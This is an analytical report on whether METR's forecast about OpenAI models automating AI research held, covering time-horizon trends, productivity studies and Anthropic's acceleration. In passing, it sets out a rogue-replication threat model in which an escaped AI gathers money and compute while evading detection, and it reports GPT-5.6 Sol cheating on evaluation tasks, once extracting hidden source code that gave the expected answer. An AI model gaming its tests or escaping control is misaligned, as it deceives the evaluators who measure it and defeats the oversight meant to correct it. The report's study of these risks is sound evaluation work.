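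The strongest dissent came from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared such forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements of them. A gap in level is also compatible with METR's trend, since METR has found that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work but grow at similar rates. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026, which is harder to reconcile with METR's trend. This finding covers only four months at one company, but if the gap keeps widening, the doubling time on METR's tasks will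 be a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving at real research.

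## What did METR conclude about automated AI research, and did its forecast hold?

METR concluded that the systems OpenAI might develop by May 2026 were unlikely to make AI researchers ten times as fast, and very unlikely to manage rogue replication. It argued that even the longest time horizon it projected for OpenAI would fall short of what either would require. The OpenAI models METR later measured stayed well below that projection, so the forecast held as far as outsiders can tell. An Anthropic model exceeded the projected time horizon within the same six months.

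### The projection to 20 hours

To get an upper bound, METR resampled its task results many times, and each sample gave both a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years. METR then extended each sample into the future, which amounts to the usual growth formula with 60 days added:

H(d) = H₀ × 2^((d + 60)/D)

The starting horizon H₀ and the doubling time D come from the sample, and d is the number of days since the model's release. The extra 60 days are METR's allowance for unreleased models. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one sample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

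A rough calculation shows how cautious that was. If the horizon starts at 2 hours 42 minutes and the extra 60 days are included, it reaches about 5 hours 35 minutes by the end of April with a seven-month doubling time, or about 9 hours 30 minutes with a four-month doubling time. Reaching 13 hours 25 minutes would require a doubling time of just over three months. The 60-day allowance alone raises the projection by about 20% with the seven-month doubling time and 40% with the four-month one.

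METR thought most other ways of extrapolating from the same data would give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its ceiling. It needed some of that margin because April is a few weeks short of the full six months.

The 97.5th percentile reflects only the uncertainty in METR's data, assuming growth continues as before, so it is not the probability that the forecast would be right. METR excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and compute scale-ups from the forecast without estimating how likely they were. It also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

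### Why 20 hours would not be enough

A model at the ceiling would still fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert more than 20 hours. METR's examples included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and running a language model on servers so that it keeps working when hardware fails. METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about four times shorter, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for an unfamiliar board game.

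A tenfold speed-up leaves little time to deal with such failures, because work that used to take a researcher ten hours must take one. METR argued that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Checking would then take more than the whole hour, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. If checking took 20% of the original time, the speed-up could be at most fivefold. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

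This limit applies only if people keep checking the code in detail. A company could have other AI systems review the code, or accept more errors in exchange for speed. The calculation also doesn't cover the other half of METR's threat model, in which AI causes a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way.

Speed-ups smaller than METR's tenfold threshold could matter too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk through automated research, and objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. A similar objection applies to the threshold METR chose in November 2025.

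METR also argued that AI agents are less useful in practice than their test scores suggest. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks. METR therefore treated 20 hours as an upper bound on real-world ability as well as on test performance.

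The argument about rogue replication relies even more on this gap. An escaped AI would have to acquire money and computing power and keep them while police and fraud-prevention teams tried to detect it. METR expected this to require much more complex and reliable work than its software tasks. That is plausible, but METR did not test whether the model could obtain or defend resources, so its conclusion is a judgement of how hard this would be.

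OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the five tests behind OpenAI's finding that the model was below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests included replicating published AI research from scratch and reproducing code changes that OpenAI staff had made. The model did modestly better than its predecessors on all five. The finding is consistent with METR's view of the model, but it is not evidence about the models OpenAI would build next.

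### Productivity after early 2025

METR's productivity evidence was already dated when METR made the forecast. The original experiment ran from February to June 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). The 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

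| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later results understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. But even a 38% reduction in time, the most favourable end of the intervals, is only a 1.6-fold speed-up. The missing programmers and tasks would have to be very different from those in the study to bring the average near tenfold.

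METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, within the period of the forecast. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra work that matters little, such as building an interactive dashboard the project doesn't need. METR considers value the better guide to progress in AI research.

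Even these answers may be too high. Participants in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. In the survey, seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both exaggerated. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

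Data on code output point to somewhat larger gains. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the inference.

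The gap between AI's test scores and its usefulness therefore persisted into spring 2026, but AI was now useful to experienced programmers, though it had seemed useless to them a year earlier. It had plausibly doubled output for some groups. That is still far from a tenfold increase, so METR's conclusion holds even though the original evidence for it no longer does.

### The models that followed

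The six months ended on 19 May 2026. The table compares the main models of the period with METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Relation to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours each | Below the projection |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No score in METR's May 2026 list | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Below the projection, but not an OpenAI model |
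| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Above the projection, but not an OpenAI model |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure | Released after the six months |

OpenAI's three measured models were close to what a seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have predicted. The comparison is inexact because METR made its forecast on its original task suite but scored these models on the larger one, which had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 37% higher time horizon. Raising the forecast's upper bound in the same proportion, and allowing for METR's correction in March, gives roughly 15 to 18 hours, so the three models were even further below the bound than the table shows.

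The missing score for GPT-5.5 is a bigger gap in the evidence. METR cautions that its published results do not cover all of the most capable models, since it has limited capacity and skips some releases. METR may therefore never have scored OpenAI's best public model of the period.

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, so Claude Mythos Preview does not contradict it, but the model's result shows that METR's bound was less cautious than it looked. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March 2026, and the confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If OpenAI had built this model, the figure of 13 hours 25 minutes would probably have been exceeded within about four months, and the 20-hour ceiling would have been in doubt. METR could not have checked whether the model exceeded that ceiling, because its tasks gave unreliable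 results above 16 hours.

METR's forecast also covered models that OpenAI had built but not released. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June 2026, but if OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, as METR's projection allowed, that model existed within the six months. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how cheating is counted. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

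METR fell back on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is mildly reassuring about what OpenAI had in-house in the spring, but an assessment that relies on the trend is poorly suited to detecting a break from it.

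OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use of its models and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, so METR learned more about OpenAI's internal systems than the public could. It still depended on OpenAI for the information.

### Ten times faster researchers or twice the progress

The closest look at AI's effect on research inside a company is METR's study of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval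 from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The estimate is sensitive to METR's choices. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

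Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

AP (2026) reported that, according to the finding, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's tenfold threshold concerns the speed of researchers, not the pace at which models improve. Researchers are only one input to progress, so doubling the pace may require speeding them up far more than twofold, and Anthropic may have been closer to the threshold than the doubling suggests.

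Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having seen the unredacted report. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase.
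2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that the rate of improvement grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore arrives at roughly tenfold.

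Anthropic employees informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If these estimates are right, Anthropic had more or less reached METR's tenfold threshold by October 2026, even though its overall progress had only doubled.

Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible, and METR's experiments show how unreliable self-reports can be. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration in progress had been 1.3-fold or threefold. If we assume equal contributions in the first two steps and attribute all of the acceleration to AI, those values imply researcher speed-ups of about 2.6-fold and 25-fold. The public evidence is therefore compatible with Anthropic being well below or well past the threshold.

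This gives outsiders less reason to be reassured by released models, though it doesn't refute METR's forecast, which was about OpenAI and ended in May. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI for the six months METR's forecast covered.

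Anthropic uses a lower threshold than METR did. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy applies once progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had passed METR's projected time horizon months earlier, so METR's assessment of low risk gives some support to its view that such a horizon is not enough for catastrophe.
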